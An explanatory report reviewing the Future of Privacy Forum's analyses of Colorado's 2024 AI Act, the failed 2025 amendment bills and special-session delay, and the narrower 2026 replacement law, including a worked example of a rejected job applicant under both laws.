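# The Future of Privacy Forum's analyses of the Colorado AI Act and the proposals to amend it

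## The 2024 Colorado law as FPF read it

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit think tank in Washington that studies data and technology policy and gets most of its funding from the private sector. Since 2024 it has closely followed the Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act, or "CAIA" in FPF's documents), which Colorado enacted in May of that year. The Act set rules for businesses that build or use AI systems to help decide such things as who gets a job or a loan. Colorado postponed the law in 2025 and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement (the 2026 Act) on May 14, 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), gives its effective date as January 1, 2027.

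FPF's main documents on Colorado are these:

- May 2024: a short post for general readers, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which announced the signing and a two-page fact sheet.
- July 2024: a twelve-page policy brief by three members of FPF's US legislation team, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*. FPF wrote it to inform public understanding of the law, according to a companion article, the Future of Privacy Forum's *A First for AI*.
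- September 2024: a report for policymakers by the same three people, Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), *U.S. State AI Legislation*, which compares Colorado's law with bills in other states.
- May 2026: a chart comparing the 2024 Act with its replacement, in which the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) addresses its takeaways to FPF members. FPF published an article on the subject the same month.
- July 2026: the letter to Attorney General Phil Weiser, on rules under the 2026 Act and a separate chatbot law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* gives the aims as clearing up compliance ambiguities and keeping the rules compatible with existing privacy law.

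The July 2024 brief is the baseline for the rest. It covers the law in eight parts, nearly all of which summarize the provisions and then offer "Observations". In these, the brief compares Colorado with other states, reports who objects to what, and sometimes speculates about how enforcement would go, but it makes no recommendations.

### Who and what the law covered

The 2024 Act put duties on developers, who build an AI system or substantially modify one, and on deployers, who use a high-risk system. One company can be both. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system is high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services,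 health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on the term "substantial factor". Under the statute, a substantial factor is generated by an AI system, assists in making the decision, and is capable of altering the outcome, whether or not it does. A recruiter who consults an AI-generated score before choosing whom to interview is probably using a high-risk system, even if the score doesn't change the choice.

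In the September report, Rice and colleagues call AI's role in the decision the most debated question of scope for state lawmakers. They place Colorado's term, "substantial factor", between two alternatives, and neither industry nor civil rights groups supported it. A lower threshold would cover any system that "facilitates" a decision, which industry says could include spreadsheets and scheduling tools. A higher one would cover only a system that is a "controlling factor", which civil rights groups say a company could escape by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. The report cites an investigation of 391 employers under New York City's Local Law 144, a hiring-tool law with a "substantially assist" test, which found 18 posted audit reports and 13 transparency notices. Those numbers are consistent with the civil rights groups' worry, but they don't show how many employers dodged the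 law and how many used no covered tool.

Rice and colleagues first point out that the 2024 Act had no size threshold. It applied to any developer or deployer doing business in Colorado, whereas state privacy laws usually apply only above a certain revenue or volume of data. The Act also excluded a long list of technologies, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers. Critics might find the list redundant, since the exclusion ended once a tool became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. FPF guesses that the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, wanted to avoid the kind of complaints about overbreadth that draft rules from California's privacy regulator had drawn.

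### The duty of care

The Act's central provision was a duty of care. Developers and deployers had to take "reasonable care" to shield consumers from algorithmic discrimination if they knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic. If a company had met the Act's other requirements and any rules from the attorney general, there was a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, and the state had to prove otherwise.

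The brief describes both duties as covering risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of a system, but the Colorado General Assembly put those words only in the developer's duty. A deployer that used a tool in an unplanned way would therefore still have had to take care over the foreseeable results.

Rice and colleagues contrast Colorado's duty of reasonable care with the flat prohibitions on algorithmic discrimination in California's AB 2930 and a District of Columbia bill. A prohibition can amount to strict liability, under which a company is liable for a discriminatory result however careful it was. They think Colorado's wording "likely" avoids that, and that enforcers would instead apply a proportionality test, weighing the circumstances and industry standards to judge whether the company did enough. No court had applied the provision, so this is a prediction. It seems sound, because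 a presumption of reasonable care would serve no purpose in a strict-liability law. In the September report, Rice and colleagues add that industry representatives supported the approach in concept, while consumer advocates worried that it departs from civil rights standards.

The brief's other main observation is that the Act appears to cover both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group, regardless of intent. An example is a hiring tool that marks down gaps in employment and so screens out more women than men. The brief also suggests that the word "unlawful" may signal an intent to confirm existing civil rights law rather than expand it.

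These two readings are consistent if "unlawful" modifies "impact" as well as "treatment", because the Act would then cover only disparate impacts that some other law already forbids. Rice and colleagues note in September that a disparate impact is not in itself unlawful under existing law, and that deciding whether the practice behind it is discriminatory takes further analysis. Polis saw a bigger departure from existing law. In the signing letter, quoted by Colorado Politics (2025), the governor objected that the bill was "regulating the results of AI systems use, regardless of intent". According to the brief, Polis also asked lawmakers to refocus it on intentional discrimination. As a counterpoint, FPF reports only that federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates consider disparate impact a necessary part of any non-discrimination rule for AI.

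### What developers and deployers had to produce

Developers had to give deployers documentation covering the kinds of data used to train the system, its known limitations and discrimination risks, how the developer had tested it and tried to reduce bias, and how to use and monitor it. They also had to provide the information a deployer needed for its own impact assessment and publish a summary of their high-risk systems. FPF compares this division of duties to privacy law, where the company that decides how to use personal data has more duties than the contractor that processes it.

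Industry objected most to the incident reporting requirement. A developer that learned, from its own testing or from a deployer's credible report, that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had ninety days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers. Rice and colleagues note that this went beyond the Connecticut bill on which Colorado modelled its law. Industry argued that developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because developers had to disclose only what their own testing or a deployer's report revealed. FPF raised a concern that is harder to answer, which is that a developer may struggle to tell bias against one individual from an illegal pattern against a group, and so to know what to report.

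Deployers had more to do:

- They had to run a risk management programme, naming the people and processes responsible for finding and reducing discrimination. It had to be reasonable in light of the deployer's size and a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- Every year, and within ninety days of a substantial modification, they had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, discrimination risks and mitigation, data, performance metrics, transparency and monitoring.
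- They had to review each system annually to check that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination, and report any discovery to the attorney general within ninety days.

Nothing in this list prescribes how to measure bias. Rice and colleagues see that as a way to avoid the problems in New York City, where critics fault Local Law 144 for mandating audits with undeveloped standards or unsuitable metrics. Civil society groups replied that companies would have too much leeway to declare their own systems non-discriminatory. The presumption strengthens their objection, because a company could choose the test, document the result and then rely on that record as part of its evidence of care. The attorney general could have limited this leeway by rule, and the Future of Privacy Forum asks in its companion article whether some metrics would be unacceptable.

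The exemption for small deployers was narrower than it appears in FPF's brief. FPF gives two conditions: the deployer had fewer than fifty full-time employees and did not train the system on its own data. The law also required the deployer to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, to ensure that any continued learning used data from other sources, and to give consumers any comparable impact assessment it had received from the developer. A business that met all these conditions was exempt from the requirements for a risk programme, an impact assessment and a public website statement. It still had a duty of care and had to comply with the consumer rights in the next part of the law. FPF doubts that headcount is a good measure of risk, and points to the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing.

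### What consumers could ask for

Before using a high-risk system to help make a decision about a person, the deployer had to tell that person it was doing so and describe the system and its purpose in plain language. If the decision went against them, the person could get the principal reasons for it, including how much the system had contributed and what data it had used. They could then correct wrong data and appeal.

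FPF's brief treats technical feasibility and the consumer's best interest as limits on human review, while its companion article treats both as limits on the appeal itself. In the Colorado General Assembly's text, feasibility limits only the human review, and the best-interest exception, which covers cases such as those where delay might endanger someone, applies to the opportunity to appeal. FPF expected stakeholders to ask the attorney general to define both terms. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported a more basic complaint from the Colorado Technology Association, that people can't tell whether discrimination caused a decision and so could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". This is accurate, because the right to appeal did not depend on any sign of discrimination.

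A separate provision required businesses to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. FPF reads it as applying to any entity with a consumer-facing system, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes it the same way. However, the enacted wording names only "a deployer or other developer", and the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a high-risk system.

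### Enforcement and the open questions

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and individuals could not sue under it. A company facing enforcement had an affirmative defence, which it had to prove, if it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework. The brief presents the NIST framework as enough to meet the second condition. The signed text lists the NIST framework "and" an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, though a company could instead use an equivalent framework or one the attorney general designated.

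Rice and colleagues end with questions they thought only amendment, rulemaking or litigation could settle:

- Could the attorney general bring two discrimination claims over the same conduct, one under the Act and one under civil rights law? The brief calls this a potential double jeopardy concern. Double jeopardy is mainly a doctrine of criminal law, and the practical worry is duplicate civil claims.
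- Could individuals use information disclosed under the Act to press their existing civil rights?
- Could a company facing a civil rights suit point to its compliance with the Act as a defence?

The statute goes further towards answering the last of these than the brief suggests. The Colorado General Assembly provided that the presumption and the affirmative defence apply only to the attorney general's enforcement actions under the Act, and that the Act does not affect other rights, claims and defences. So a company could not have used either protection in a civil rights suit. The text does not address whether a judge in such a suit might still have treated a good impact assessment as evidence of responsible conduct. The same clause helps individuals a little, since it does not stop a rejected applicant from using the deployer's explanation in a claim under another law.

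### A law its governor wanted changed

Rodriguez drafted the bill in coordination with Connecticut senator James Maroney, after a multistate working group of lawmakers. Byte Back (2024) reported that FPF facilitated the group. Connecticut's version then failed, leaving Colorado to proceed alone. The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22, and the Senate gave final approval by 28 to 7. On May 17, 2024, Polis signed it "with reservations", according to the signing letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that he complained of a "complex compliance regime", a patchwork of state rules, and a risk to innovation. He wanted industry and others to fine-tune the provisions before they took effect in February 2026. The attorney general's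 office, by contrast, had testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

Colorado was already preparing to revise the law when FPF published its brief. A companion bill, House Bill 24-1468, enlarged the legislature's AI task force from 15 members to 17, The Colorado Sun reported, and widened its mission to AI and bias. In June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez committed to revising the Act ahead of the 2025 session, with a narrower definition of AI and a lighter burden on small companies that only use other firms' software. In the introduction to the brief, published a month later, Rice and colleagues say they describe what the Act will do "if enacted in its current form", although it had become law two months earlier. FPF wrote in a companion article that the Act's scope, substance and allocation of responsibility might change.

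## The 2025 amendment bills and the delay of the effective date

By the end of 2024, industry groups and public interest groups had asked the legislature's AI task force to change the 2024 Act in opposite directions. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce set out industry's requests in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a redraft dated December 20.

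The three trade groups wanted developers to be responsible only for risks they knew about. The Act also covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which the groups said would force developers to predict how customers might use their systems. Under their draft, deployers would no longer have to report their own discrimination, and the attorney general could demand documents only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation. A person who lost out in an AI-assisted decision could complain to the attorney general but could no longer appeal to the company. Complaints might reveal trends across companies and industries, as the groups argued, but they would not reopen the decision. The person would also have little information to include in a complaint, because the groups wanted to reduce the company's explanation to a notice identifying the AI system and stating that it had been a substantial factor.

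In a set of slides titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, thirteen labour, consumer and civil rights groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, asked legislators to keep the Act's broad coverage, ban discriminatory systems outright and let individuals sue. Their main argument was that if the law covered only AI that controls a decision, a company could conclude that its own system was exempt and say nothing. Nobody else would know about the system, so the company's conclusion would go unchallenged. The coalition said that companies had "almost totally ignored" New York City's hiring law for this reason, but the low number of published notices is not enough to support so strong a claim.

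The coalition also warned that many of the provisions industry disliked were already compromises. An early version of the bill had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". Public interest groups refused to accept that, and lawmakers narrowed the exemption to trade secrets. The trade groups' draft restored the old wording. The coalition said that if lawmakers reopened the point, it would push to remove the trade secret exemption.

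### Senate Bill 318

Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the 2024 Act, introduced an amendment bill, *Senate Bill 25-318*, in the Colorado General Assembly on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The table compares the bill as introduced with the 2024 Act and the trade groups' draft.

| | 2024 Act | Trade groups' draft | SB 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | Violation of state or federal anti-discrimination law | Violation of local, state or federal anti-discrimination law |
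| Duty of care | Reasonable care, with a rebuttable presumption for companies that comply | Kept, but compliance is enough to satisfy it | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No self-reporting | No self-reporting |
| Appeals | Any adverse decision, with limited exceptions | None; complaint to the attorney general | Only decisions based on wrong data or unlawful information or inferences; none for competitive or time-limited decisions |
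| Curing a violation | A defence for companies that find and cure it and follow a recognised framework | 90 days to cure after a notice from the attorney general | A defence only if the company cures it within seven days, it affected fewer than 1,000 people and there was no negligence |
| Start date | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for most duties; May 1, 2026 for notices to consumers |

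The biggest change would have been dropping the duty of care. Most of the procedures would have stayed, including the requirements that deployers have a risk management programme, complete impact assessments and check for discrimination every year. But the attorney general could no longer have pursued a company that did all this and still failed to take reasonable care.

The new definition of algorithmic discrimination would have settled a question FPF raised in its 2024 brief by tying the Act to existing civil rights law. It would not have fully met Polis's objection that the Act ignored intent, because some of the statutes the bill listed, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, can cover unintentional discrimination in employment.

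SB 318 also split the Act's threshold in two. Companies would still have had to notify consumers wherever AI was a substantial factor in a decision, but the risk programme, impact assessments, corrections and appeals would have applied only where AI made the decision or was its "principal basis", meaning that no human meaningfully considered the available data and had the authority to change the outcome. This partly addresses the coalition's worry about hidden systems, since a company would have had to disclose a system even if staff reviewed its output. But the company would still have judged for itself whether that review was meaningful.

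The bill's new exemptions were wide:

- The ceiling for small deployers would have risen from fewer than 50 employees to fewer than 500 in 2027, then fallen to 250 in April 2028 and 100 a year later. The exemption would also have covered corrections and appeals.
- Employers that used AI only to recruit outside candidates would have had no deployer duties until the end of March 2027, whatever their size. After that the exemption would have shrunk in steps, to employers with fewer than 15 staff from April 2030. To qualify, they had to keep to the developer's intended uses and pass on any comparable impact assessment from the developer.
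- Young developers with little revenue or outside investment would have escaped some documentation duties, as long as deployers used their systems for only a limited number of decisions a year.
- Developers that released their model weights openly would have had almost no duties. The same went, from 2027, for developers that did not promote their systems for consequential decisions or whose contracts ruled out such use.

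The coalition had said even a 50-employee threshold was too high. The hiring exemption was an even larger concession, because hiring is one of the main uses of AI the Act was meant to cover.

Elsewhere the sponsors adopted the coalition's requests, in places almost word for word. Impact assessments would have had to consider accessibility for pregnant, breastfeeding and disabled people, deceptive trade practices, and breaches of labour and privacy law. Deployers would have had to name the system and its developer, and explain which personal traits it assessed, how it assessed them and why they were relevant. A deployer that couldn't make these disclosures accurately would have been barred from using the system. The bill's terms for curing violations were much closer to the coalition's position, which was a limit of 100 affected consumers, than to the trade groups' position.

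The bill appeared to take seriously Polis's requests for tighter definitions, a narrower scope and simpler governance, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The exemptions did reflect those requests, but the companies that remained covered would have had more to assess and disclose.

The limits on appeals would have mattered most to job applicants. They would have barred appeals of "competitive" decisions, in which someone else's success necessarily meant the applicant's failure, as when no openings remain. This addressed the Colorado Technology Association's complaint that people could appeal any adverse decision, but a rejected applicant for a filled job could not have appealed even if the system had used wrong data.

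On May 5, the Senate's Business, Labor, and Technology Committee killed the bill by postponing it indefinitely (BillTrack50, 2025). The session had two days left, and the sides had not reached a deal. Rice (2026) calls the year's negotiations "contentious" in *SB 189*, FPF's later comparison chart. This may have been because the bill required concessions from both sides. Industry would have been freed from the duty of care but would have had to accept longer notices and a seven-day cure period, which the coalition would have gained in exchange for accepting the hiring exemption. An attempt the next day to add a delay to an unrelated bill also failed, so the effective date remained February 1, 2026.

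### Four bills in a special session

Polis called lawmakers back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap that federal tax changes had opened. The governor put the AI law on the agenda too. In the call, which the Colorado General Assembly's *2025B Senate Cumulative Journal* (2025) reproduces, Polis asked them to address its "impending and costly implementation" but did not prescribe how. Lawmakers introduced four bills:

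- Senate Bill 25B-004 (SB 4), from Rodriguez, replaced the 2024 Act with a shorter law on disclosure and liability.
- Senate Bill 25B-008, from Senator Baisley, repealed the Act and affirmed that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a business uses. A Senate committee voted 3–2 against advancing it on the first day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025).
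- House Bill 25B-1008 relied on the state's existing consumer protection law and added a duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI.
- House Bill 25B-1009 kept the Act but limited consequential decisions to those about employment or public safety, as the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B-1009* (2025) describes it. Lending, housing, health care and insurance would all have dropped out. The bill also changed the effective date.

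Some law firm summaries written before the session use drafting numbers instead. For example, SB 4 appears as "SB 17" in a summary on LexBlog.

SB 4 was the sponsors' second attempt in four months. The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) still describes a law with fewer duties than the 2024 Act but wider coverage. The bill applied to any "algorithmic decision system" that businesses use to "assist, inform, or replace" human decision-making, including systems based on ordinary statistics. This wording closely resembles a California definition that the coalition had said most public interest groups would prefer, and is also close to the low "facilitates" threshold that industry had criticised.

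Developers would have had to give deployers certain information about their systems. Deployers would have had to give information to people affected by a system's decisions and let them correct the data it used. Anyone offering a generative AI system would have had to tell users they were dealing with one. The duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments would have been removed.

Joint and several liability would have replaced them. If a deployer's use of a system broke any law, the developer and the deployer would both have been liable. Under this kind of liability, an injured person can generally recover the full loss from either party and leave the two to divide the cost. A software company could therefore have had to pay for discrimination by an employer that used its product. Under the 2024 Act, by contrast, each company's liability depended on the care it had taken itself.

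House Bill 1008 would have regulated AI much more lightly. It would have let the attorney general sue a developer or deployer whose use of AI violated the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, according to Plural Policy's *HB 25B-1008* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B-1008* (2025) defined a consumer as a resident acting in an individual or household context and "not in a commercial context". The 2024 Act explicitly covered employment decisions, but it is unclear whether a job applicant would have met the bill's definition of a consumer.

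### How a rewrite became a delay

By the weekend of August 23, SB 4 and House Bill 1008 were the only two AI bills still advancing. FastDemocracy's *HB 25B-1008* (2025) records that the House gave its bill preliminary approval on August 24 but postponed the final vote on August 25. Talks between lawmakers, businesses, technology companies and unions had reached a stalemate. All sides then "begrudgingly agreed" to a plain extension of the effective date, according to *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*, by the credit union trade group GoWest Association. Liability was probably one of the hardest points to settle, since SB 4 would have made developers liable for their customers' violations, while House Bill 1008 relied on existing consumer law.

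The House passed the final version of SB 4 on August 26. The eight-page bill replaces February 1, 2026 with June 30, 2026 throughout the 2024 Act and changes nothing else of substance. Its title still refers to increasing transparency for algorithmic systems. Baisley, who had wanted to repeal the Act, and Lisa Frizell, a sponsor of House Bill 1008, are among the final bill's Senate sponsors. Titone, who had sponsored SB 4 as introduced, is not listed as a sponsor of the final version.

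Polis cited cost as the reason to act before February. Wilson's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* also quotes him as wanting the matter "settled". In 2024, the trade groups had asked for an extra year without giving a separate reason. But they had argued for a right to cure because companies acting in good faith might miss technical requirements in a novel law, and that reasoning also supports giving companies more time to prepare.

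The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a member of the coalition, opposed delay as well as repeal. It blamed "intense lobbying efforts" since the Act's passage and said that SB 4, as introduced, cut the law down to the most important individual rights. The coalition's point about hidden systems gives some support to the objection to delay, because until the notices began, many people would not learn that AI had contributed to a decision about them.

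The delay kept all of the Act's protections in the statute and moved the effective date past the 2026 regular session, giving lawmakers another chance to agree. It did not reduce the eventual cost of compliance, and it left businesses unsure which version of the law to prepare for. FPF later wrote of "prolonged uncertainty" for businesses.

### FPF's account of 2025

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) does not appear to have published a comparison of the 2025 Colorado bills. Its two national surveys from that year treat Colorado mainly as a model that other states declined to follow. *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025), the July preview, reports that few bills resembling the Colorado law gained "meaningful momentum". The only standalone bill on private-sector "high-risk" AI to pass a legislature was Virginia's, which the governor vetoed. The preview does not mention SB 318, which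 had died two months earlier.

The full report, *The State of State AI*, followed in October. In it, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, of which legislatures passed 20 that placed direct obligations on industry. Gluck, Do and Rice also found that lawmakers were moving from broad frameworks towards narrower disclosure rules. Connecticut's Senate, for instance, narrowed a broad bill on high-risk AI to focus mainly on transparency, but the bill still did not become law. SB 4 as introduced fits the same pattern, though FPF does not draw the connection.

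According to the report, industry and free-market advocates warned that laws like Colorado's could stifle innovation and harm American competitiveness. Critics also likened such laws to the European Union's AI Act, and civil society groups replied that Colorado's was much narrower. The report adds that although Colorado's duties did not spread, Utah and Montana enacted laws that drew on its ideas of high-risk systems and consequential decisions.

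The special session appears only in an endnote, which describes SB 4 as a five-month delay. FPF's count of 20 enacted laws excludes SB 4 because it leaves out bills that only extend an earlier law's effective date. In the supplement, Gluck and colleagues list bills that passed at least one chamber, but none from Colorado, where SB 318 never left committee. Excluding delays is reasonable in a survey of new obligations, but the totals don't show that Colorado's legislature had spent much of the year trying to rewrite the country's broadest AI law.

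FPF gave its own explanation only in May 2026, after Colorado had replaced the Act. *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* refers to "failed negotiations in 2025" and says that a deregulatory shift and other states' failure to pass comparable laws "left Colorado as an outlier". It reports that industry complained compliance would burden small businesses most, while labour, consumer and civil rights groups continued to support the law.

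FPF's account explains the pressure to change the Act better than it explains why the talks failed. Rodriguez and Titone had twice offered to give up the duty of care, in SB 318 and in SB 4 as introduced. By August the two sides were divided mainly over what should replace it. FPF's account does not describe the competing proposals and goes straight from the failed talks to the working group that Polis convened afterwards.

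## FPF's side-by-side comparison of the 2024 law and its 2026 replacement

After the 2025 talks failed, Polis's working group unanimously backed a framework for replacing the 2024 Act. Six weeks after the group published the framework, with less than two weeks of the 2026 session left, Rodriguez introduced a bill that adopted most of it. Business and consumer groups welcomed the bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026).

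Rice prepared FPF's seven-page comparison chart before Polis signed the bill. The chart has three columns: a summary of the 2024 Act, a summary of the proposed text, and FPF's verdict with its reasons. It links to the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Lawmakers later changed little that bears on the comparison, so amendments rarely explain differences between the chart and the signed text. The exception is that the introduced text gave a start date only for developers' disclosures, while nearly all of the signed Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

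### What the new law covers

The 2026 Act regulates "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. Rice writes that the bill covers a narrower set of technologies and a "potentially broader" set of decisions than the 2024 law, with fewer exemptions. In its article on the signed law, the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the scope is "not easily characterized as simply narrower or broader".

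FPF's main reasons for calling it narrower are these:

- The technology must process personal data. (This probably excludes little, since a tool that assesses a person nearly always does.)
- Its output must actually influence the decision, whereas under the 2024 Act it was enough that the output could alter the outcome.
- There are new exemptions for advertising, routine academic administration, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer.

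FPF calls the 2026 law broader because a decision only has to "relate to" something like a job or a loan, without having a "material legal or similarly significant effect". The law also drops several exemptions, including those for AI-enabled video games, public-interest research, and systems that meet federal standards.

The signed text supports FPF's overall conclusion, but the chart misses two differences between the laws. Rice lists legal services among the areas both laws cover, but the Colorado General Assembly left them out of the new one. The 2024 Act also protected only Colorado residents, while the new law protects other people too if a company doing business in the state assesses them for an opportunity there.

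FPF's suggestion that the new law may reach further on pricing is doubtful. FPF points to the law's addition of decisions that "delay" or alter a person's access to a service, but those words limit which pricing decisions count. Under the new law, a difference in price or terms must be reasonably likely to limit, delay, deny or fundamentally alter access, whereas the 2024 Act covered any decision with a material effect on cost or terms. The 2024 Act might therefore have covered software that set a somewhat higher but affordable rent for one tenant, while the new law might not.

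### How much influence is enough

Rice treats a "non-de minimis" factor, meaning one that is more than trivial, as a higher threshold than a factor "capable of altering the outcome". The full definition supports FPF's conclusion, because the Colorado General Assembly also requires that the output affect the outcome. But the chart quotes only the half of the definition without this requirement. On that wording alone, the opposite conclusion is at least as plausible, because a factor can be more than trivial and still be unable to change the result.

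A recruiter's scoring tool probably fell under the 2024 Act even if the score did not change the recruiter's decision, whereas the 2026 Act covers the tool only if the score actually affects the outcome. But the practical difference may be small, because the new definition lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can affect an outcome. The attorney general could argue that any score a recruiter considers is enough.

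The attorney general's rules may settle this. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, reports that the August draft offered a "low" and a "high" threshold for a non-de minimis factor. An interim draft followed on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to the interim draft's presumption of material influence and asks the state to narrow it to the statutory standard.

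### Whether employment means only hiring

The Future of Privacy Forum states in its article that the new law covers "hiring decisions only". In the earlier chart, Rice wrote more cautiously that the bill "does appear to" limit employment coverage this way. This reading is probably based on the phrase "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which seems to describe a job that has not yet started.

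Other parts of the text support the opposite reading. Consequential decisions include those about "compensation for" a covered area such as employment. Rice's summary of the bill includes that wording, and the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, also mentions compensation related to employment. The bill defines "consumer" to include employees as well as job applicants, and an adverse outcome can be a decision that "terminates" an opportunity. The phrase about an employer-employee relationship may be there only to exclude independent contractors.

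Some of this wording also applies to other areas, such as an agency terminating someone's benefits, so it doesn't prove that the Act covers every dismissal or promotion. But the Act probably covers software that sets employees' pay. An employer that relied on FPF's article could wrongly assume it had no duties for that software.

### What companies must do and disclose

Rice says the bill "pares down" the duties of both developers and deployers to limited transparency, which is a fair summary. The bill removes the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments, reports of discrimination to the attorney general, and the general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Developers and deployers must now keep records for at least three years to show that they complied.

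FPF is less accurate about what developers still have to disclose. Both the chart and the article describe a cut from "disclosures and documentation" to a "general statement". But the 2024 Act already required a general statement along with other documents, as Rice and colleagues wrote in FPF's 2024 brief. The new law also requires more than a general statement. Developers have to give deployers:

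- a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information deployers need for their own notices to consumers.

Developers must also notify deployers of material updates and changes to the intended use, which neither FPF document mentions.

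The 2026 law makes an important cut to what developers' documents must contain. Developers no longer have to describe their bias testing and mitigation, as the 2024 law required, and FPF's article notes this loss of bias-related information. They also have to disclose only known limitations, rather than reasonably foreseeable ones. An employer buying a hiring tool will learn what it is for, but may not learn whether anyone tested it for bias.

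### A rejected job applicant under both laws

Suppose a Colorado resident applies for a warehouse job. The employer uses another company's tool to score and rank the applicants, interviews the top twenty, and rejects the resident, who ranked sixtieth. Both laws cover the tool, and both require the employer, as deployer, to tell the applicant about it.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The employer says it is using the system, describes it in plain language, states its purpose and mentions any right to opt out of profiling | The employer says it uses the tool and how to get more information; a prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough |
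| After the rejection | The employer gives the principal reasons, how and how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, the employer describes the decision and the tool's role, and explains the applicant's rights |
| On request | Not needed for the explanation above | The tool's name, version and developer, and the categories and sources of data, as far as the developer has supplied them |
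| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | As far as commercially reasonable |

The applicant's biggest loss is the right to know the principal reasons for the decision. Under the new law, the employer could say that software ranked the applicants and that the employer interviewed those at the top, without explaining why this applicant ranked sixtieth. If the tool recorded two years of experience instead of five, the applicant could have the number corrected, but the employer would not have to correct the score.

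Rice instead says the bill narrows consumer rights by offering explanation, correction and appeal only for adverse decisions. But the 2024 Act already had that limit, and the chart lists the Act's versions of these rights under the heading "Adverse Decision Rights".

Human review is now stronger in one respect, because the Colorado General Assembly requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". FPF's documents mention neither these conditions nor the 30-day deadline. The conditions would not help the applicant if the employer could show that a review was commercially unreasonable, which may be hard to judge when thousands of people apply.

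If the tool marked down older applicants, the 2024 Act would have let the attorney general take action against the employer or the developer for failing to use reasonable care. Under the 2026 Act, the attorney general can act only over failures such as missing notices or records, or a refusal to honour an applicant's rights. Applicants can still sue for discrimination under existing law.

In such a suit under state law, the court would assign each company its share of the fault. The developer could be liable if it had sold the tool for ranking applicants, but not under this part of the law if the employer had taken a tool meant for planning staff training and used it for hiring.

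### Enforcement and liability

Rice finds that the bill has fewer "safe harbors", or protections for companies that meet certain conditions. It drops the rebuttable presumption, the affirmative defence and the small-deployer exemption, and gives companies 60 days to cure a violation. The cure period is less secure than it appears in the chart, because it applies only if the attorney general considers a cure possible and expires on January 1, 2030. The attorney general also need not offer it for knowing or repeated violations.

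The loss of the small-deployer exemption matters less than it seems, because no deployer now has the duties from which it excused small companies.

The chart also understates the attorney general's power to make rules. Rice writes that this power no longer extends beyond consumer rights and transparency, but the 2026 law allows any rules "necessary to implement and clarify" it. The law also requires rules on consumer rights and on notices after an adverse decision, whereas the 2024 Act left all rulemaking optional. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time post.

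Rice calls the new liability provisions "novel". They are milder for developers than the joint and several liability in SB 4, because the 2026 Act creates no such liability beyond what existing law allows.

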